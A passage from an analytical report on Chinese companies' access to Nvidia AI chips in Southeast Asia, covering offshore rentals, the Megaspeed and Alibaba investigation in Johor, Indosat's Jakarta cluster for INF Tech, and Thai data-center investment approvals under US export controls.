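Part of the disagreement is about how much computing power Chinese companies hold in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate. Using that figure would lower the rented share only from 36% to 34%. Leaving out rentals has a much larger effect. The totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude offshore rentals, so using them to compare American and Chinese computing power understates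 what Chinese companies can use.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate of China's total, based on workloads instead of chips. It came to 2.8 million, nearly the same as the first. The match is weaker support than it seems because the second estimate assumes that 20% of all China's chips are working at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The second estimate also can't separate rented chips from those in China.

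The rented total may have grown since these estimates appeared in spring 2026. If DayOne has opened the four newest buildings at Nusajaya and Chinese companies use most of the campus, one million is probably too low for late 2026.

#### Why rented chips matter for training

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak, since the distance to China hardly matters once the training data has reached the cluster. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle for some models.

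Rented chips may matter more for training than their share of the total suggests. Many of the foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally are H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China and that is better at running models than training them. According to Garcia Herrero, two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. The rented clusters include B200s, which are faster than the H100.

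Chinese factories would also struggle to replace them quickly. In a Hudson Institute piece, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 on 8-bit numbers, so the planned Aolani cluster alone would equal a fifth to three-fifths of Huawei's output for the year.

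## Megaspeed, Alibaba and the Johor servers

The Chinese technology company Alibaba has reportedly rented Nvidia chips in Johor from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth in about two years. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Singaporean officials since February 2025. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to send them controlled goods. By then, neither government had announced charges against Megaspeed or a finding that its chips had reached China.

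### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed started in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games business. In March 2023 it took its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to Liang (2026) in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, became managing director that month.

In November 2023 Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner for Asia-Pacific, according to a letter on Megaspeed's website cited by Reuters (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026). The same month, Swiftdata, a newly registered Singapore company, became Megaspeed's sole owner, and the US headquarters rule took effect.

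Bloomberg later described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and found that the company's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That would buy about 150,000 H100s at $30,000 each. It would buy about 66,000 B200s, equal to some 165,000 H100s, at the price per chip of ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster, a price that covers whole racks. Both figures are probably too high, because the first leaves out the cost of the rest of the server and the second assumes B200s, few of which were on sale before 2025. But even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about a tenth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

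The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up what it called suspicious activity. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also that month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

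The two departments have not published what the agents found during the visit. It took place in Singapore, where Megaspeed's registered address is in an office tower. The agents could question people and ask for documents there, but they presumably couldn't count servers in Johor.

### Owners and money

Swiftdata still owns Megaspeed. Liang reports that Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only registered director of both companies and that his whereabouts are unclear. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm there.

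Alice Huang's role is also hard to determine from the registry. Liang lists her as a director only from March to November 2023, but both governments describe her as chief executive after that. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

Speedmatrix, a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, held much of the group's property. It had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. If all of that had been H100s at $30,000 each, it would have owned about 70,000 chips. The real number must be lower, since a company's assets also include cash, deposits and other equipment.

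Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In return, the companies pledged some of their assets to Apex. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. Corporate filings confirm that Apex has a security interest in Speedmatrix but don't disclose the amount.

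In a large rental, a bank usually lends against the customer's promise to pay, but here Alibaba apparently supplied the cash itself. The person who spoke to Reuters said such prepayments are common between data-center firms and their customers. Still, $4.2 billion is a large sum, equal to more than 90% of the hardware imports that Bloomberg counted. If most of it went to Megaspeed, Alibaba may have paid for nearly everything Megaspeed bought, but the source didn't say how much went to the other companies.

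The pledge gave Apex a claim on Speedmatrix's assets if Speedmatrix failed to deliver, much as a mortgage gives a bank a claim on a house. But Apex has a Chinese parent, so under the headquarters rule it would have needed a US license to receive the chips, and BIS would probably have refused. The pledge was therefore useful mainly if Apex could force a sale to someone else.

### Did the chips go to China?

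Little public evidence bears directly on this. The US departments wrote of "potential export control violations" and of criminal conduct that "may have occurred". The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. That help could mean shipping the chips or renting them out. According to Reuters, no authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

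Megaspeed says it operates legitimately and complies with US export controls. It has also said that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). China has denied the allegation too.

A count of the chips would be much better evidence than any of these statements. On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips and check its compliance with export controls. Megaspeed is paying for the review and may be able to decide how much of it to publish, so the result will be more credible if investigators can match the serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records.

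Electricity bills would offer another check. Running all the hardware that $4.6 billion could buy would take roughly 175 to 280 megawatts, depending on the type of chip. If Megaspeed's data centers drew far less than that, investigators would have to ask where the rest of the hardware was. Some of it could be in storage or waiting for a building, so low electricity use would not prove that the missing hardware was in China.

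Other cases make diversion through the region plausible. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, accusing them of routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) does not name the front company.

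Singapore is also prosecuting four people and four companies over server purchases from late 2023 to early 2025. None of the defendants belongs to the Megaspeed group. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that those servers had gone to Malaysia, but he could not say whether any chips had continued to China, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. These cases explain why investigators would look closely at a large, little-known buyer, but they are not evidence of what Megaspeed did with its own chips.

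### Did Alibaba use them remotely?

The case for remote use is much stronger because several kinds of evidence support it. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's Johor site. Reuters' source said Apex's payment was for rented computing capacity, and the filings show Apex had a financial stake in Speedmatrix.

Alibaba has not clearly denied renting. After the listing, it said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". A company that had lawfully rented chips in Johor and used them over a network for years could truthfully say the same.

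The amount of computing power Alibaba received is less certain. At $3 an hour for each B200, which would leave the owner some margin over the cost of hardware and power, $4.2 billion would cover about 32,000 chips for five years. That would be close to the size of ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster. Alibaba could have rented more chips for a shorter time, and it may not have received everything it paid for. The $4.2 billion also includes capacity from companies other than Megaspeed.

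### Was it legal at the time?

Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal throughout Megaspeed's time as an Nvidia partner. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, whether anyone broke the law depends on who owned Megaspeed, what Alibaba paid for and what Megaspeed told its suppliers.

#### Ownership

Under the headquarters rule, suppliers would have needed a license for every advanced AI chip they sold Megaspeed from November 17, 2023, if a company in China controlled Swiftdata or if Megaspeed really had its headquarters there. Alice Huang's nationality alone would not have triggered that requirement.

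Even then, a supplier was not automatically liable for sales before January 2025, because the rule at that time applied only if the supplier had "knowledge" of the buyer's Chinese headquarters or parent. Speedmatrix had acquired its 8.8 billion ringgit of assets by the end of 2024, so the older test would cover most of the chip sales in that total. Whether Nvidia and the server makers broke the law could therefore depend on what they knew about Megaspeed's ownership. US authorities have not charged Nvidia.

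#### The rental

An ordinary rental to Alibaba was probably legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security called its limits on remote supply "new restrictions", and they took effect on November 19, 2026, long after Apex and Speedmatrix made their deal.

The prepayment makes this less like an ordinary rental. If Speedmatrix used Apex's money to order servers to Alibaba's specifications and for Alibaba's sole use, BIS could argue that Alibaba was the real buyer and that the headquarters rule applied.

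Alibaba's best answer is that Speedmatrix owned the machines and sold a service. Customers often pay in advance for things they never own, and a creditor with a claim on equipment has not bought it. This argument seems right if Alibaba only prepaid. It would be less convincing if the contracts let Alibaba decide what Speedmatrix bought, where the servers went and who else could use them.

This uncertainty also affects what counts as "diversion". Chips can reach an unauthorized end user without leaving Johor. If US officials treat Alibaba as the end user, they could say that Megaspeed diverted chips to a Chinese company even if every server is still in its rack. Alibaba could deny this on the grounds that it only rented.

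#### Singapore's law

Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Such declarations can be a crime there even if US export law allows the purchases. In the separate prosecution, three people are accused of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that companies in their group would be the end users of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Each charge of fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison.

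By that standard, a false answer to a supplier's question about the end user could be criminal even if the actual end user was lawful. Investigators would need to show that Megaspeed gave its suppliers false information, but not that a chip entered China.

As part of a wider investigation of several companies, Singapore has already given Alice Huang a stern warning, a formal caution used instead of prosecution, and barred her from returning. Garekar does not say what conduct led to the warning, and she links to a Straits Times report that police found insufficient evidence of offenses relating to Megaspeed. The company and six people linked to it are still under investigation.

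### Why the US acted in November 2026

Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years before it listed the company.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the Commerce Department stopped its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Eight days later, the Commerce and Justice departments published their joint timeline, partly to correct what they called inaccurate public reporting. Both accounts may be partly true, since Commerce could have stopped its own work when Justice took the lead. The timeline does not mention Nvidia's lawyer. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the investigation.

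Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not yet listed Megaspeed. He also asked whether Nvidia had known it was selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). His remark went further than anything investigators had announced. Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee export controls and national-security risks.

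BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, so Megaspeed was an exception to a year-long pause. Reuters reported that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the list loses its value when it stops growing, because buyers of restricted goods keep moving to new intermediaries. Political pressure explains the timing of Megaspeed's listing better than new evidence does. Commerce had announced no new evidence, although it may have some that it has not published.

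### The listing and Alibaba's reply

日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026) reports that BIS filed the listing as Federal Register document 2026-23999 and applied it the same day. The committee that decides on additions to the Entity List includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. A Commerce official said that all seven companies had some link to Megaspeed.

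| Company | Country in the listing | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company and Nvidia partner |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that prepaid for computing |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
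| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

One entry appears to list the wrong country. Malaysia's trade ministry said that PT Megaspeed International is not a Malaysian company and does not run or rent a data center in Malaysia, according to Tan of The Business Times.

BIS added the companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were already helping to divert advanced AI chips or would do so later. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred. The committee can act on a risk without the proof of a crime that prosecutors would need, so the listing adds little to the public evidence about where Megaspeed's chips went.

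Alibaba plans to fight Apex's listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). It called the listing "erroneous" and said it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Because BIS based the listing on risk, proof that Apex never moved a chip might not be enough. Alibaba may also have to persuade officials that its ties to Megaspeed create no future risk of diversion.

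Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything under US export controls, including many spare parts and much software, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS also treats any transaction with a listed company as a warning sign. Malaysia is advising data-center operators not to host or serve the companies, so Speedmatrix could lose its data-center space as well as its supplies.

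Alibaba's money is also at risk. If Speedmatrix can't keep its servers running, Apex will have to rely on its pledge, but Apex is even less likely than before to get a license to take the chips. Finding another buyer has also become harder, because the November rule on remote access requires a license for most sales of such chips within Malaysia, except to companies with American headquarters or parents.

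### Singapore's complaint

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on November 12, 2026, that it had received only limited assistance from the United States despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department, especially about Supermicro. The two countries had worked together at least once before, when they jointly visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

American help matters because a case about false declarations depends on what a buyer told its supplier. If the supplier is American, some of the emails and witnesses Singapore needs may be in the United States. Investigators in Washington may not want to share material they could use in their own prosecution, but neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has given that reason publicly. When The Straits Times asked about the complaint, the Justice Department pointed to its earlier announcement of the Supermicro arrests, and the FBI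 did not reply.

The dispute has since eased. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case in Washington with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that both countries agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations.

The day after the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around US controls and that its investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Officials are checking end users and documents for breaches of Singapore's own law, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, Straits Times, 2026).

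## Indonesia: Batam, Indosat and a Chinese AI company as tenant

In October 2025 the Indonesian phone company Indosat finished installing 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. The deal was small, but journalists have named every company between Nvidia and the Chinese user, so seeing how each US rule applied at each step is much easier than with Megaspeed's chips.

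### From California to Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal reported the case in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the California server maker that was later to supply ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Aivres found Indosat a customer, INF Tech. Indosat bought the racks for about $100 million only after INF Tech had signed a contract.

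INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed.

At 72 chips per rack, the cluster has 2,304 chips and draws a little over 4 megawatts. It provides about 5,800 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.6% of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would take about four months to match outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That capacity is far from the frontier in late 2026 but is plenty for the specialized finance and science models that INF Tech reportedly wanted to train.

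According to some accounts, the chips ended up in China. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* describes the servers as arriving on "Chinese shores", and Asia Times wrote that the Journal had reported diversion into China. Tom's Hardware places the servers at Indosat's site in Jakarta, which is much more likely because lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US export rules. They would be very unlikely to say that about an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China.

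### How the US rules applied

| Step | Relevant US rule in 2025 | Why nobody needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California | Entity List, which includes Aivres's reported part-owner, Inspur | Aivres is an American company and not on the list |
| Aivres sells racks to Indosat in Jakarta | Headquarters rule | Indosat is Indonesian, and chips for Indonesia needed no license that BIS enforced |
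| Indosat rents computing power to INF Tech | None for ordinary rentals | BIS treated computing capacity as a service |
| INF Tech trains models | License if a supplier knows of use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | INF Tech says it does no military research |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for the second step, but BIS dropped the rule five months before the racks were in place. Thea Kendler, the former Commerce official, told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the buyers of chips as well as the exporter. Without it, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

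The rule might not have prevented the deal, although Tom's Hardware says it would have. The order was about three times the limit for the rule's small-order exception, so Aivres would have had to apply for a license, but applications for Indonesia had a presumption of approval. The rule would have stopped INF Tech only if BIS had attached a condition barring Chinese users.

#### Who owns Aivres?

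The table assumes that Aivres is not a Chinese company. The US put Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in March 2023 over claims that it had worked on military supercomputers. Asia Times reports that in August 2023 the accounts of Inspur's listed unit called its wholly owned American business Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems, and that the unit's next annual report did not mention the business. BIS listed six more Inspur companies in March 2025, but not Aivres.

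According to the Journal, Inspur owned about a third of Aivres's parent company. That is below the threshold BIS set in September 2025, when it extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. But the New York Times described Aivres as an Inspur subsidiary in September 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror, the Times reported that the business had kept its offices and staff when it changed its name. Aivres does not publish its ownership, and it did not respond to the Journal.

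Under the headquarters rule, Nvidia may have needed a license to sell to Aivres if Aivres's ultimate parent was in China, even before Indosat or INF Tech was involved. If Inspur was only a minority shareholder, that sale was ordinary domestic business.

The Times found that from April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres sent Southeast Asian buyers at least $5.6 billion worth of technology. Computers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 chips, 30 times as many as INF Tech's Jakarta cluster holds. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow US rules.

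Indosat's ownership raises a similar but weaker doubt. When Indosat bought the racks, its controlling shareholder was a joint venture between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. But Ooredoo reports Indosat as a subsidiary in its accounts, so Indosat's ultimate parent is more likely to be in Qatar than in Hong Kong.

#### Was INF Tech the real buyer?

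The headquarters rule could also have applied to the second step if INF Tech was the end user of the racks from the day Aivres sold them. This case fits that argument better than most because Aivres had found the tenant before the order was placed, and the order matched the tenant's needs. Aivres could not have said it didn't know about the Chinese customer, so the only question would have been what "end user" means.

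Indosat was still in a stronger position than a shell company. It paid for the racks, keeps them in its own building and can rent them to someone else when INF Tech leaves. The lawyers the Journal consulted evidently treated INF Tech as a service customer, which was the usual reading of the rules in 2025. BIS could have challenged that reading without writing a new rule, but it would have had a good chance of losing.

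INF Tech told the Journal that it complies with US export controls. Nvidia defended the sale much as it later defended the ByteDance plan. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said.

### Indosat's partnership with Nvidia

Indosat was Nvidia's first cloud partner in Indonesia, and its Nvidia business began with domestic customers. Its cluster of older H100 chips serves Indonesian banks and mining companies, according to a May profile of Sinha in Fortune (2026). It is also working with Nvidia, the American network-equipment maker Cisco and the communications ministry on a national AI center with Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* presents the center as a way for Indonesians to create AI as well as use it.

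The INF Tech deal shows the limits of that market. Indosat waited for a foreign customer whose contract would cover $100 million of Blackwell racks before buying them, as compute-rental firms in Malaysia do, rather than buying the racks first and then looking for Indonesian companies to use them.

In August 2026 Indosat and Arsari Group, the conglomerate of President Prabowo Subianto's brother, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, launched a service that rents out Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. They also announced fiber-optic routes between clusters and a $22 million assembly line for AI hardware, according to Investortrust's *Indosat and Arsari Group Launch AI Digital Highway* (2026). The line would cost about as much as seven of the racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech. It could give Indonesia some assembly work, but the chips would still come from Nvidia and fall under US controls.

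That month Indosat's Qatari parent, Ooredoo, announced a much larger venture. It plans a multibillion-dollar computing platform called Zankore with Nvidia and the Finnish equipment maker Nokia, and Fortune (2026) reports that the target is Southeast Asia. An international platform that large can't depend on Indonesian banks and mines for business, so its customers' nationality will matter to US officials as INF Tech's did.

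### Jakarta and Batam

Indonesia had 580 megawatts of data-center capacity in July 2026, according to its senior economy minister, about half of what Johor alone had a month later. The minister wants to reach 1,300 megawatts and hopes that Nvidia will invest. *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (Lempp, 2026) reports the minister's estimate that the extra 720 megawatts could cost up to $720 million, or about $1 million per megawatt. That is far too low for complete data centers. The extra capacity would cost about $6 billion at Malaysian building costs, or about $27 billion with chips included, based on Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus.

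Most of the existing capacity is around the capital. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) calculates that Greater Jakarta has 67.7% of the combined total for Greater Jakarta, Batam and East Java. If that share applies to the minister's figure, there are about 390 megawatts around Jakarta and 190 in the other two areas together. The individual sites are modest. Digital Edge, one of the larger operators, has 40 megawatts in two buildings, and a single Equinix site has 32.

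More than 20% of Jakarta's rentable data-center space was vacant in mid-2026, so a company like INF Tech would have little trouble finding room for a few dozen racks, provided the building could supply each rack with enough power and cooling.

#### Batam's link to Singapore

Batam is about 20 kilometers from Singapore, and data can make the return trip in about a millisecond, so an operator there can serve customers in Singapore almost as if the servers were in the city. KPMG calls the island a secondary hub with significant investment in very large sites. Its operators were slower to build than Johor's, but an AI project could change the island's position.

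In June 2026 Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company backed by Nvidia, announced a 360-megawatt campus in Batam. BP Batam, the government agency that manages the island's free-trade zone, welcomed the plan (Putut ATP, 2026, *BP Batam Sambut Investasi AI Firmus Technologies*). The campus alone would provide half the growth the economy minister wants. DayOne is a partner in the project, which includes a connection between Batam and Singapore.

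Firmus expects access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026). The planned 360-megawatt campus could run about that many Blackwell chips if the figure counts only power for IT equipment, or about 137,000 if it also includes cooling. Later chips draw more power each, so fewer would fit in either case.

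The company also expects $25 billion to $30 billion from committed customer contracts in the first six years of its partnership with Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Australia's AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026). That comes to about $3 per hour for each of the 170,000 chips, if they all ran for six years. Since $3 is close to a full rental price, the contracts would have to cover nearly all of the computing power. Firmus could then borrow against the contracts, but losing one large customer would cut its revenue sharply.

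### Domestic demand and data rules

Indonesia has about 285 million people, by far the largest population in Southeast Asia, and its law requires some of their data to stay in the country. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to store and process data in Indonesia, with narrow exceptions. Private companies may generally keep data abroad if Indonesian authorities can access it, and banks need their regulator's approval to put important systems abroad.

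These rules create steady demand for ordinary cloud services, which Amazon and Microsoft also supply from their Indonesian regions. Batam counts as Indonesia under the rules, so a bank could comply by keeping a backup there, which it could not easily do in Johor. But the rules create little demand for large AI clusters. Handling a ministry's records or a bank's accounts takes far less computing power than training a model, and the rules give foreign AI developers no reason to come to Indonesia.

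Private demand could grow, but investors have become less hopeful about it. Fortune's profile of Sinha describes a long slump in Indonesia's technology sector, after years in which investors bet on the country's young, connected population. Sinha blames startups for chasing high valuations. For the next few years, sites as large as Firmus's will probably need foreign tenants to fill up.

### Coal on Java, gas on Batam

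Indonesia gets roughly 60% of its electricity from coal. On Java, where Jakarta is, the state electricity company PLN contracted for more power plants than it needed, so the island has had a surplus for years. The surplus helps data centers get power, but a coal plant emits about twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as a gas plant, so cloud companies with climate targets have a reason to prefer Malaysia or to pay for solar and geothermal power in Indonesia.

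The minister's target looks manageable nationally. Running 1,300 megawatts of servers at full power all year, in buildings with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, would take about 15 terawatt-hours, around 5% of the roughly 300 that PLN sells annually. Data centers already use 7% of Malaysia's electricity.

Supplying power is harder on Batam because the island has its own small grid, which runs mainly on natural gas and can't draw on Java's surplus. The grid's peak demand was well below 1,000 megawatts in the mid-2020s. Firmus's campus alone would add more than a third to that, so Batam will need new power plants as well as new lines. If those take longer to build than the campus, the chips may have to be installed later or elsewhere.

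### The government's response to the US rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued the rule requiring licenses for many chip shipments to Indonesia and four other countries. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported that the Indonesian government was still reviewing the rule's effects three days later, while analysts warned of harm to investment and operations.

The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, gave a fuller response on November 27, reported in Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). She said the government would agree on a single position across ministries, enforce existing rules against misuse of digital infrastructure, and ask Washington to explain how licensing will work. She acknowledged short-term uncertainty for companies building data centers but said most AI services Indonesians use, such as product recommendations, fall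 outside the rule.

Hafid also urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computers for. This would be a change for a company like Indosat, whose chief executive had described a test of whether a customer "clears all the regulations". Operators can check a customer's name and owners fairly easily, but its work is much harder to check if it rents whole servers. Hafid announced no inspections or penalties.

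New regulations are unlikely to fill that gap soon. In June the ministry submitted two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, writes that they set broad principles and are also meant to attract investment in talent and infrastructure.

Nvidia's halt on server shipments to the region is a more immediate problem. Indonesian customers heard about it from Dell, Supermicro and other server makers, according to a Financial Times report that Antara cites. Hafid's ministry said the companies had not notified it directly. The halt could delay even shipments that BIS would license.

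According to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on December 1 that Washington looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports of American AI. He said only trusted partners would keep their access, but did not say what would make a partner trusted.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) describes an exception to the new rule for US-headquartered companies. Indosat and Firmus can't use it, so both will probably need licenses for their next Nvidia chips. BIS will decide case by case, and Indosat will have to explain its contract with a Chinese tenant, which was lawful, on the usual reading of the rules, when Indosat signed it.

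## Thailand: investment approvals, power and suspected diversion

At two meetings in January and May 2026, Thailand's Board of Investment (BOI) approved about $30 billion of data-center projects, roughly as much as Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. A single TikTok project accounts for more than four-fifths of the Thai total.

Thailand has also come up in two American smuggling cases. In one, prosecutors name Thailand but say the orders fell through. In the other, they say servers worth at least $510 million reached China through a Southeast Asian company. Journalists, not prosecutors, identified that company as Thai.

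### Tax breaks and faster permits

The BOI is the government agency that grants tax breaks to investors. It can exempt an approved company from corporate income tax, which is normally 20% of profits, for up to eight years in most cases. It can also let the company import machinery duty-free, own land and bring in foreign specialists.

The FastPass program speeds up permits for selected projects. The Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) coordinates the customs, environmental, industrial-estate and power agencies so that waiting for one agency's decision doesn't stall construction. By May 2026 the program covered 25 projects in various industries, worth 223 billion baht ($6.8 billion), according to the BOI's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges*.

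### What the BOI has approved

In 2025 the BOI approved 1.87 trillion baht of investment, of which data centers made up 746 billion, or 40%, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. It approved seven more data-center projects worth 96 billion baht in January 2026 and another three worth 913 billion in May. TikTok accounted for 842 billion of the May total. The rest of the January and May approvals came to 167 billion, less than a quarter of the 2025 data-center total.

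These are the largest projects from the two meetings, plus one by the Chinese operator ZDATA that Orissa International's *Thailand Approves Data Center Investments Worth over 3 Billion USD* (2026) lists in a separate group of approvals.

| Company | Based in | Approved investment | Server capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | China (parent company ByteDance) | $25 billion | Not announced |
| DAMAC | United Arab Emirates | $1.4 billion | 200 MW |
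| True Internet Data Center | Thailand | $1.4 billion | 223 MW at three projects |
| GSA | Thailand and Singapore | $1.2 billion | 120 MW at two projects |
| Bridge Data Centres | Singapore | $746 million | 134 MW |
| ZDATA | China and Singapore | $283 million | 80 MW |

GSA is a joint venture between Singtel and two Thai companies, Gulf and AIS (The Nation Thailand, *BOI approves THB 96bn data centre investments for digital hub status*, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have together pledged about $7 billion for Thailand, some of it spread over 15 years.

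Apart from TikTok's, the projects in the table cost $3.5 million to $10 million per megawatt. That is enough for a building with power and cooling but not for advanced AI chips, which tenants would have to supply.

TikTok's project is different because it consists mainly of servers, which the company will install in Bangkok and two nearby provinces. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per megawatt for DayOne's Nusajaya campus, including chips, $25 billion would pay for about 650 megawatts. But the headquarters rule makes it hard for TikTok to own advanced AI chips. If TikTok buys cheaper ordinary servers instead, the same money would pay for much more capacity, so the approved sum may cover many years of purchases.

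Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TikTok "invested" $24.61 billion this year, but that is almost certainly the value of its investment approval, which is not money already spent.

Reuters also reports that Thailand had 42 data centers in February, with 3,400 megawatts of server capacity and about 750 billion baht of investment. Most of that capacity can't have been operating. Knight Frank ranks Johor third in Asia-Pacific with 1,110 megawatts, so Bangkok must have less than that. The investment total nearly matches the BOI's data-center approvals for 2025, which suggests the 3,400 megawatts is mostly the capacity of approved projects.

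### Power

Thailand generates more than half of its electricity from natural gas. Output from its own gas fields has fallen over the years, so it increasingly imports liquefied natural gas, which the war in Iran has made harder to get.

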